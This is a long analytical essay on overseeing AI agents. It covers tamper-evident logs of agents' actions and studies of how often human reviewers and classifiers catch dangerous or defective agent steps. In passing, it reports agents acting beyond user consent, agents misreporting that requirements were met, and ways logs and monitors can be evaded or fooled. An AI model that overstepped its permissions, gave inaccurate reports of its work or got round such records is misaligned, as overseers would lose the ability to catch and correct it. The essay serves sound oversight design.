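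Digital signatures make a log harder to rewrite. The recorder signs each entry with a secret key, and readers check the signature with a matching public key. A manager who can edit the log but doesn't have the secret key can't sign the new version. Readers still have to trust whoever keeps the key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that in NovaFabric, which signs and seals records of agents' runs, a person with the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

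### Sending the latest hash outside

Storing a copy of the latest hash where the manager can't change it removes most of this power. Suppose the gateway sends 2fd8 to the company's outside auditor at 11:00. The manager can still rewrite all three entries, but the third will then have the hash 61c7, which doesn't match the auditor's copy. The auditor can't read the invoice from the hash, so sending it reveals very little. A timestamping service can provide similar protection by signing the hash together with its arrival time, which proves that the record existed by then.

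Whoever receives the record used to check a log must be independent of the people who might rewrite the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log, to which its operator can only add entries, may reveal tampering, but its readers still have to trust that operator. Sharif's draft Agent Audit Trail specification suggests keeping two copies. The agent's operator keeps one in a searchable database, and a compliance team or outside auditor keeps the other in an append-only store. Software compares the two hourly or daily.

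Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries made since the last published hash. If the company's 10,000 daily steps are spread evenly over eight hours and it publishes a hash after every 100 steps, this window is just under five minutes. Publishing more often shortens it. But an intruder who takes over the recorder can write false entries from then on, and those entries will form a valid chain. The published hashes protect only entries made before the break-in, a limit that Bindschaedler and colleagues take from Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 work on secure logs.

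### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check only one payment in a chain, an outsider has to recompute every hash from the disputed entry to the published one, which could mean seeing thousands of entries about other suppliers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

Suppose that the log has a fourth entry, in which the agent emails the supplier. Call the hashes of the four entries a, b, c and d. The company computes:

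ab = H(a, b)

cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)

The company then publishes the root. To prove that the changed bank account is in the log, it gives the auditor entry 2 and the hashes a and cd. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get b, combines a and b to get ab, and combines ab and cd to get the root. If this matches the published root, entry 2 was in the log when the company published the root. The auditor does not need to read the other three entries. Computer scientists call the two supplied hashes an inclusion proof.

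Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Thirteen hashes are enough for 8,192 entries and 14 for 16,384, so a log of 10,000 entries needs 14. At 32 bytes each, 14 hashes take up 448 bytes. Zhang measured a 448-byte proof for a log of 10,000 entries in PunkGo, the software behind *Right to History*, and generating it took about 19 milliseconds.

The same tree can prove that the log has only grown. Suppose that the auditor keeps the root of the first four entries, and the next day the company adds entries 5 and 6, with hashes e and f. The new root is:

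new root = H(old root, ef), where ef = H(e, f)

The company supplies ef, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the manager had edited entry 2 overnight, the result would not match. For most other log sizes, this consistency proof needs a few more hashes, but it stays short.

This method is widely used outside AI. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, uses Merkle trees to record the certificates that prove websites' identities. According to Zhang, it protects billions of these certificates.

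### One log for the auditor and another for the insurer

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. Suppose the invoice company shows its auditor a log in which nobody approved the new bank account, and shows its insurer a log in which the clerk did. Both logs have valid inclusion proofs, and each day's version only adds entries to the previous day's. Neither reader can detect the deception from one log alone. Computer scientists call this equivocation, or a split view.

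The auditor and the insurer could expose the fork by comparing roots over the phone. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, comparison with the published roots detected all ten such forks, while checks of a single log detected none. Zhang's design is for people who run agents on their own computers, where there may be no second reader, so it would need to publish its roots to an outside service for the same protection.

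Outside organisations called witnesses can do this comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last root it signed for a log. When the company presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. Readers reject any root that lacks the required signatures. If the company later inserts a missing approval among the earlier entries, an honest witness that signed the log without it will refuse to sign the altered version.

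Requiring more signatures makes a split view harder to create but makes publishing easier to interrupt. If there are three witnesses and readers accept any two signatures, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view, because it can sign both logs while the company shows each honest witness only one. If readers require all three signatures, the company would have to corrupt all three witnesses, but one witness's broken server could stop the company from publishing new roots.

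Agent Flight Recorder replaces witnesses with a public blockchain, a shared ledger with copies on many computers, designed so that no single organisation can rewrite it. The recorder publishes a root for each batch of entries. Each root also covers the previous one, so a missing batch would be noticeable. This is most useful when two organisations are in dispute and did not agree on a neutral party beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for an internal audit. They add that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already agreed on an auditor. The blockchain does not store the entries themselves, so the company can still lose them or refuse to hand them over.

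### Entries before and after each step

If a recorder writes only after a step has finished, someone who controls it can leave out an embarrassing step, and the remaining entries in the chain will still link together without a gap. Paired entries before and after a payment, as in Sharif's draft, make such an omission harder.

Suppose the recorder logs the authorisation "about to pay $24,000 to account 9082" and sends the hash to the auditor. If someone then suppresses the record of the outcome, the unmatched authorisation remains, and if they delete that too, the log will no longer match the auditor's hash. An outcome without an authorisation suggests that the step skipped the gate. A payment that never reaches the recorder leaves neither entry, so the company still needs the bank's ledger to find it.

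The label on an entry does not prove when someone wrote it. A recorder could write both entries after the payment and mark one of them "pre-execution". The draft forbids this, but checking the chain would not reveal it. The company could get an outside timestamp for the authorisation before it releases the money, then compare that time with the bank's. Sharif estimates that a timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so timestamping all 100 consequential steps would take five to 20 seconds a day.

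The draft includes a sample log in which an agent transfers £500. The agent checks the recipient against a sanctions list, the gateway records a decision to approve, and the payment starts ten milliseconds later. The whole session takes 1.21 seconds. An AI model made the decision to approve, with a stated confidence of 0.97, and no person took part. A reader who checks only that an approval comes before each payment could mistake this one for human oversight.

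The designs differ on refused attempts. Sharif requires an entry whenever the system denies a decision, and the entry must be written before anything is executed. Zhang's program writes nothing when an agent tries to act outside its permissions. Zhang calls this a deliberate trade-off and relies on a limited budget of actions to discourage repeated attempts, though a user could turn on logging for them. This is a serious omission for an overseer, because four failed attempts to change a bank account would be a good reason to look more closely at the fifth.

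### Three designs compared

The table compares Agent Flight Recorder, Right to History and the Agent Audit Trail draft.

| | Agent Flight Recorder | Right to History | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom readers must trust | The recorder, until it publishes each root | The recording program and anyone with full control of the computer | The recorder, which may be the agent, and whoever stores the log |
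| What carries a signature | The message that publishes each root | The root, on export | Each entry, optionally |
| Typical time per entry | 0.05 milliseconds | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds | About 2 milliseconds with a signature |
| Size | 512 bytes per entry | 448-byte proof at 10,000 entries | 500 to 2,000 bytes per entry |
| Tampering tests | Detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork | Detected one edit | None |

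The times are not directly comparable. Zhang's figure includes checking permissions and saving the entry to a database, and Sharif gives benchmark figures without describing the tests. The Agent Flight Recorder figure is the median, and closing a batch of 100 entries takes up to about 30 milliseconds more. A plain log in the same experiment took 0.02 milliseconds and 272 bytes per entry.

All three cost little compared with human review. At two milliseconds per entry, recording 10,000 steps a day would take 20 seconds of computing, while reading them would take a person about 83 hours. Publishing can cost more. By Bindschaedler and colleagues' figures, publishing a root after every 100 steps would cost the invoice company about 23 cents a day on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or nearly $690 a day on Ethereum itself, though fees on both fluctuate.

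The perfect detection results mainly confirm that the software compares hashes correctly, because a changed entry will almost certainly have a different hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues used artificial workloads and ran each tampering test once at each of ten positions. Zhang recorded five actions, edited the third directly in the database and found that it no longer matched its stored hash.

The source of each entry matters more than these differences in speed. Agent Flight Recorder intercepts tool calls and records what the tools return. In Zhang's design, the agent runs a command itself and then submits the result. The recording program checks that the submission has the right format, but not that the command ran or that the reported result is accurate. At the invoice company, this would produce a well-protected record of what the agent claimed, which is not enough to satisfy premise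 2.

There is no agreed standard, and Sharif's draft is one of several competing proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In AGTP-LOG, a draft on the IETF's website (2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent without the platform's key can't forge its own trail. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is another individual draft. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* sets out plans for a common format that would connect a user's request, the agents it passed through and the resulting actions across several organisations.

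### What hardware attestation adds

Published hashes don't show whether the company has replaced its recorder with a version that skips certain payments, but hardware attestation can. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's administrator is not supposed to be able to alter. The processor signs a statement containing a hash of the program, and an auditor can compare that hash with the hash of the recorder's published version.

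If the tool gateway ran this way and alone held the passwords for the payment system, the company would find it much harder to make an unrecorded payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a stolen attestation key or a route outside the protected program would still defeat the check. Attestation also shows only which program is running, so it would not reveal a fault in the published version. Both they and Zhang leave attestation to future work.

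### What an intact log proves

If the hashes match, the entries have not changed since someone outside the company received the published hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* likewise limits the claim to the record's existence and integrity. If an agent read 400 boxes as 4,000, the log will preserve the wrong number.

An intact log can also be incomplete. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a language model and every expected call to the tools it monitored through a common protocol. But its records contained only about 65 per cent of all the kinds of evidence the scenarios should have produced, because the software did not yet capture some kinds of event. A chain built over those records would still pass every check, whether or not anyone had ever opened the log.

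An incomplete log can still prove wrongdoing, because Zhao's rules treat evidence for and against a claim differently. Suppose the company claims a clerk approved every change of bank details in March. One authentic entry for an unapproved change refutes the claim, provided the approval software's own log is complete for the relevant period. To support the claim, the company must show that it captured every change in March and that each one had an approval. If it can't, the claim stays undecided, however well the log protects its entries.

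For premise 3, this means the company can keep a record that people can trust later, as long as it publishes the hashes promptly and an outsider keeps them. The recorder must also capture every consequential step and record it correctly before anything is hashed, which is harder to achieve.

### Deletion and privacy

A log that exposes every deletion conflicts with people's right to have their data erased. The invoice company's log contains names, email addresses and bank accounts, and some suppliers are self-employed. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets these suppliers require the company to erase their personal data in some circumstances, but removing their entries would break the chain.

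Sharif proposes replacing a deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the entry's number, time and place in the chain, along with the hash of the original. The next entry still contains that hash, so a checker can accept the break. But the hash does not cover the tombstone's text. A manager with access to the log could replace the entry for the unapproved account change with a tombstone that describes it as a routine lookup erased for privacy. An auditor would see that an entry was gone but could not tell whether the stated reason was true. The company could reduce this risk by recording each deletion as a new entry at the end of the chain, with the name of the person who approved it.

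A neater solution is to keep erasable content out of the chain from the start. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry's full content and stores it separately. The chain holds only a hash of that content and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. The company can then delete the content without changing the chain, but a reviewer can no longer judge the step afterward, as with the hashed entries in Sharif's draft.

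The remaining hash can still reveal deleted content. Someone who knows everything in an entry except an eight-digit account number could try all 100 million possible numbers until the hash matches, which an ordinary computer can do within minutes. Short or predictable content is therefore unsafe, although Sharif's draft states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data. The usual defence is to add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and to delete that value along with the content.

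A company can also erase content by destroying its encryption key, which is especially useful when there are many backup copies, but whether this works depends on how the software creates its keys. In Agent Flight Recorder, the software uses a master secret to generate a key for each batch, then uses the batch key to generate a key for each entry. Deleting one entry's key does not erase the entry while the company still has the batch key, because the software can generate the same key again. The company could likewise recreate a deleted batch key from the master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details still identify someone. Zhang proposes a separate key for each person or organisation, which would make it easier to erase one supplier's data, but has not built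 this.

Separate keys also let an auditor who is investigating three payments out of 1,000 receive only the keys for those three, leaving the rest unread. NovaFabric also removes passwords and similar secrets, then signs a statement that it has done so. After its developer repaired the removal rules, NovaFabric removed all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes in place.

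These methods work only on records the company controls. If its agent hands a task to an outside payment firm, that firm's log may contain the same supplier's name and account number. The company can delete its own copy, but the two firms may later need matching records to settle a dispute. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests encrypting sensitive fields, limiting the purposes for which people may open them and managing how long each firm keeps them. It also notes that logs shared across organisations still need clearer specifications.

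## How well people judge the steps they review

Premise 4 is that a person who sees the record of a step judges it well enough to notice what is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which in its original default mode asks permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic attributes such habits to approval fatigue and responded with an automatic mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) decides in the user's place.

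### The classifier that decides instead

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code can read and search files without a check because that changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the programmer can review those edits later. The classifier, itself a Claude model, checks the rest, including shell commands and anything outside the project. It starts with a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through it.

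Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. This makes the classifier's evidence fairly independent of the agent. It is less clear that their errors are independent, since both are models from the same company.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| Error | Test cases | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
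|---|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the wrongful blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent figure matters most because it comes from mistakes that agents really made, but it is also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic found the 52 cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that went unnoticed.

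In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic considers the automatic mode a clear improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. The 93 per cent figure does not show how many people do so.

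### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. One reviewer rejects exactly those ten, and another rejects ten at random. Both approve 99 per cent of the requests, but the second reviewer catches an average of 0.1 harmful requests, because each request they reject has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. A reviewer who approves 93 per cent of requests rejects 70 in every 1,000, and those 70 could include every harmful request or none.

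Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97 per cent of single commands by August, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be so, but people also reject plans because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

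About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed Claude Code's prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, so those sessions provide no measure of users' judgement.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A company needs two numbers to judge a reviewer. The hit rate is the share of harmful steps that the reviewer stops, which is 100 per cent minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless steps that the reviewer stops.

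Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, connects the two. Imagine that every step gives the clerk at the invoice company an impression of how suspicious it is, on a numerical scale. Honest steps average 0 and fraudulent ones average d, and the impressions spread around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The clerk stops any step whose suspicion exceeds a threshold, c. Then:

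hit rate = 1 − Φ(c − d)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The distance d measures how well the clerk can tell fraud from honest work, while c measures only how readily the clerk says no.

Take d = 2 and a working month with 2,000 consequential steps, 20 of them fraudulent:

| Threshold c | Frauds caught, of 20 | Honest steps stopped, of 1,980 | Approval rate |
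|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16.8 | 314 | 83% |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 97% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 99.7% |

The clerk is equally perceptive in all three rows. What changes is how many honest suppliers have to wait for their money.

Rare harm pushes the threshold up. If the clerk simply wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best threshold is:

c = d/2 + ln(odds)/d

The odds are the number of honest steps for each fraudulent one. When half the steps are fraudulent, the odds are 1, the best threshold is 1 and the clerk catches 84 per cent of the frauds. When one step in 100 is fraudulent, the odds are 99, the best threshold is 3.3 and the clerk catches only about 10 per cent. The drop comes from correctly learning that an odd-looking payment is nearly always fine, not from tiredness or laziness.

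Accounting for the cost of each kind of error can bring the threshold back down. If a missed fraud costs the company 99 times as much as a wrongly delayed payment, dividing the odds by 99 brings c back to 1. That ratio is modest for a $24,000 payment. But the clerk learns the wrong ratio from experience, because every supplier whose payment is late complains, while the clerk may never hear about a fraud that got through.

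Rarity can also make people look less carefully, which reduces d. A clerk who has stopped reading can't tell fraudulent steps from honest ones at any threshold. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported that people searching cluttered images in a laboratory missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare. A company that knows only its clerk's hit rate can't tell whether a low rate comes from a high threshold or poor attention. A high threshold calls for reweighing the harm of missed fraud against the harm of false alarms, while poor attention calls for shorter shifts or better evidence.

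### How many errors reviewers catch

Anthropic ran the largest test, using 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being observed. Partway through each session, which took place in a purpose-built environment, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6 per cent). The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

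The testers' own files were not at risk, and the result supports a product decision that Anthropic had an interest in making. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent could mean that they were paying less attention, needed stronger grounds to flag a command, or both. Still, real users could catch three times as many of these commands as the testers did and miss well over half.

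The testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. It missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers blocked six of those, or 5 per cent, compared with nearly 14 per cent overall. Combining the two would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently hard for people to catch too.

A comparison of real sessions provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in automatic mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so people who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

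In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a slower kind of review than the quick approval of a command. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

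Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. In one task the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing with cancelled charges would not.

Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of those, they did something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code, and in five they tested for a plausible but unrelated fault. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Of the 28 successes, 26 came from tests aimed at a specific requirement and two from reading and editing the code by hand.

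Self-described beginners resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The rate varied more by task than by skill level, with participants resolving 75 per cent of the defects in the billing task and 8 per cent in another.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of agents that find information on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface that lists an agent's steps alongside screenshots. In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common error, made six times,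 was to estimate a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Participants noticed this three times but still didn't get the right figure.

In the final study, 12 new participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with a display designed for checking. Accuracy was 72.9 per cent with the ordinary display and 77.1 per cent with the new one, a difference too small to mean much. The breakdown of the results implies that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from two fewer rejections of correct answers.

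| | Reviewers | Errors to find | Caught |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command among routine prompts | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A hidden defect in working code | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees | A wrong answer from a web agent | 54% |

The assumption that the clerk misses 30 per cent of frauds, or six of 20 a month, looks too low. At the miss rates in these studies, the clerk would miss between nine and 17.

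The clerk's task may be easier, however, because it only requires comparing an account number with the one in a signed contract. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had to work out for themselves what could be wrong. Premise 4 is therefore plausible when the reviewer has a specific question and outside evidence to answer it, but false more often than not when the reviewer just looks over a record and decides whether it seems all right.

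### Confidence

Reviewers' confidence is a poor indicator of whether they have caught the error. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in the finished code from 1 to 5, and they gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a hidden defect remained. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Participants then saw their results, but their confidence matched their success no better in the second round.

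In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it when they used the new display, which was designed for checking. Their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the ordinary display. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were 11 such cases for each display, but a clerk who misses a fraud is a worse safeguard if they also feel surer of their judgment.

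Asking people how thoroughly they checked works somewhat better, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. Sixteen participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught one hidden defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. But participants who gave higher ratings than others did not actually check more. A company could therefore take notice when a clerk reports checking a payment less thoroughly than usual, but it would learn little from ranking its clerks by their reported thoroughness.

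### Time

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the figures overstate how much longer it took to find a defect. Keyboard activity was a poor guide to how carefully participants checked the work. Those who succeeded spent 62 per cent of the time without typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who failed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

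Participants caught the same number of errors with the new display but caught them sooner. Those who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271.

Three minutes per step may not be enough for the clerk. Participants judging web answers took nearly four minutes on average and caught just over half of the errors. If growth or a large number of wrong flags cut the clerk's time to about 30 seconds, the clerk would barely have time to open the contract. A company can at least watch for approvals that arrive faster than anyone could have read the evidence.

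### How developers oversee agents at work

Surveys and interviews give an idea of how often people review steps at all, whereas tests with planted errors show what they catch when they do. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The types ranged from running destructive commands to reading files that contain secrets, and 64 per cent of the developers said they approved at least one type this way often or very often.

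Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were not clearly more careful when approving their agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 20 per cent kept or audited a log of their agents' actions.

Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 per cent said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't aware of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone also reported more such approvals than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, and approving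 a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible. Even so, the findings don't support the idea that warning people about the danger is enough.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The developers set limits for their agents in advance, drew up plans with them, and reviewed the results, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suggest this was because the developers gave agents small jobs that finished quickly. If so, developers might pay more attention during longer jobs, or might leave more of the work unwatched.

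When reviewing finished work, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but they did not measure how many errors each one lets through. *Looks Fine to Me* partly tests one of them, relying on automatic checks, because every hidden defect in that study had passed those checks. Trusting the plan also has a weakness, since the plan is only the agent's account of what it will do. One developer gave the same job to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, which is reasonable only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

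### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues claim that people who oversee AI systems get worse at it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an industrial machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. People who start out with an AI system may never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also harm the agents, because developers train models on human responses. If a tired overseer approves bad steps, the next model may learn from those approvals that the steps were good.

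The argument is that good oversight needs skill in the underlying work, and that using agents erodes that skill. The difference between beginners and advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* supports the first claim. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation in general and on studies of other uses of AI, in which people left demanding thinking to the AI or showed signs of weaker critical thinking. They describe one finding, reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, as initial evidence.

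A study could settle whether working with agents erodes overseers' skill by measuring how many errors the same people caught before and after many months of that work, and comparing them with a similar group who worked without agents. None of the studies of agents described here did that. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with AI agents and how many hidden defects they resolved. This is weak evidence against a large and rapid loss of skill, but a single session with 36 people could easily miss a slow one. In the team's preliminary interviews, one regular user of AI said their coding skills were getting rusty. About half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues sometimes work without an agent to practise or to understand a problem properly, so many developers seem to take the risk seriously.

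The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test is not evidence of skill loss, since people don't forget how to recognise a dangerous command over 50 prompts. A rest or a change of task might reverse such a decline, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers for this reason. They also want organisations to preserve people's skill in the work itself. At the invoice company, the clerk could process one day's invoices a month without the agents. Recording the clerk's error rate on each of those days would also give the company a useful measurement.

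### Displays built for checking

If reviewers fail because the evidence is hard to find, presenting it better should help. Before their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways to summarise an agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy plus a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. The ranking is tentative because the designs were tested on different tasks and only 12 people took part. The flowchart's low score is plausible, though, because people who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

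The final design therefore centred on the checklist, but participants caught no more errors with it than with the ordinary display. One likely reason is that the researchers, who wrote the annotations by hand, based them on the agent's own record. The checklist presented that record much more clearly, but it still showed a green tick when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

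A display for the clerk could avoid this by showing the account number from the signed contract next to the one in the payment request, without either number passing through the agent. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents preview which files or resources an action will change. Developers in their survey who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. This is only an association, and careful developers may be more inclined to inspect comparisons in the first place. Wu and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether previews improve decisions or only raise confidence.

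### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues call this anchoring bias and list it among the obstacles to oversight. The obvious countermeasure is to have reviewers decide first, as in a properly independent double-check of a medicine. The clerk, for example, would enter the amount and the account before seeing the agent's entries.

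There is good reason to expect this to help with agents, but the user studies described here did not test it. The failures in *Looks Fine to Me* fit the idea, because participants who ran the supplied example or asked the agent to check itself did not decide for themselves what to look for. A participant in one of the web-agent studies similarly complained that citations led reviewers to retrace the agent's steps instead of looking at other sources.

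This method is practical only if the reviewer can do the step themselves. Entering an account number from a contract takes a minute, but writing a program before looking at the agent's version would remove most of the reason for having an agent. The method therefore suits steps with a short, definite answer, which includes most of the 100 on the clerk's list. It also records disagreements, so if the clerk's figure differs from the agent's on 3 per cent of payments, someone can find out which was right.

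### Rollback in place of approval

A company could instead let the agent act and keep the ability to undo the result. Wu and colleagues propose that agents save checkpoints so that developers can reverse mistakes rather than having to catch every one beforehand. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 34 of 175 developers mentioned something like this. Claude Code's automatic mode already lets edits inside a project through without a check for the same reason. The survey did not test whether rollback reduces harm.

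Being able to undo a step gives the reviewer more time, but someone still has to notice the error. The participants who accepted code with a hidden defect could have reversed that step at any time but saw no reason to. Rollback helps most when an error has obvious effects, such as a web page that stops loading.

The company can make some payments work this way. For example, it could let an agent change a supplier's bank details immediately, but wait three days before sending money to the new account and write to the supplier at the old address about the change. A mistaken change then costs nothing if the supplier, who knows the correct details, objects in time. No similar safeguard works for a message that leaks a competitor's prices.

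### Planted test cases

Airport screeners look for rare weapons among a large number of harmless bags. Many airports use software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a real bag and, once the screener has responded, reveals that it was a test. This lets airports measure how often screeners detect the inserted weapons during ordinary work, gives screeners prompt feedback, and makes them see threats more often. It is hard to establish how much each of these effects improves the detection of real weapons, because real weapons are so rare.

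Anthropic's swapped prompt was a test of the same type, and the invoice company could run its own by slipping one fake fraud a day among the clerk's 100 steps. The payment software would have to block the fake even if the clerk approved it. A month of testing would take about an hour of the clerk's time and produce 20 results, enough for only a rough estimate. If the clerk caught 14 of the 20, the true hit rate would be somewhere between about 48 and 85 per cent. After five months at the same level, the range would narrow to between 60 and 78 per cent. The company would also need to count how many honest steps the clerk stopped, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every fake.

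The economist David Rahman explained why such tests can be necessary in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). If a worker never shirks, a monitor can report that all is well without looking and always be right. But once the monitor stops looking, the worker has a reason to shirk. In Rahman's solution, the employer secretly asks the worker to shirk now and then and rewards the monitor for reporting it.

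In a simplified example, checking a step properly takes a clerk $1 worth of effort, and one step in 100 is a planted fraud. If the clerk catches every planted fraud they check, they gain more from checking than from approving blindly only if each catch earns over $100. If they catch 70 per cent, the reward has to exceed $143. Planting more frauds lowers the reward needed for each catch.

Such rewards can get people to check without making them better at spotting defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check. Participants were also more alert after an obvious failure, though apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed those 11 cases, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If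 it holds up, the effect of an occasional test would wear off within a task or two, so the company would have to plant tests often.

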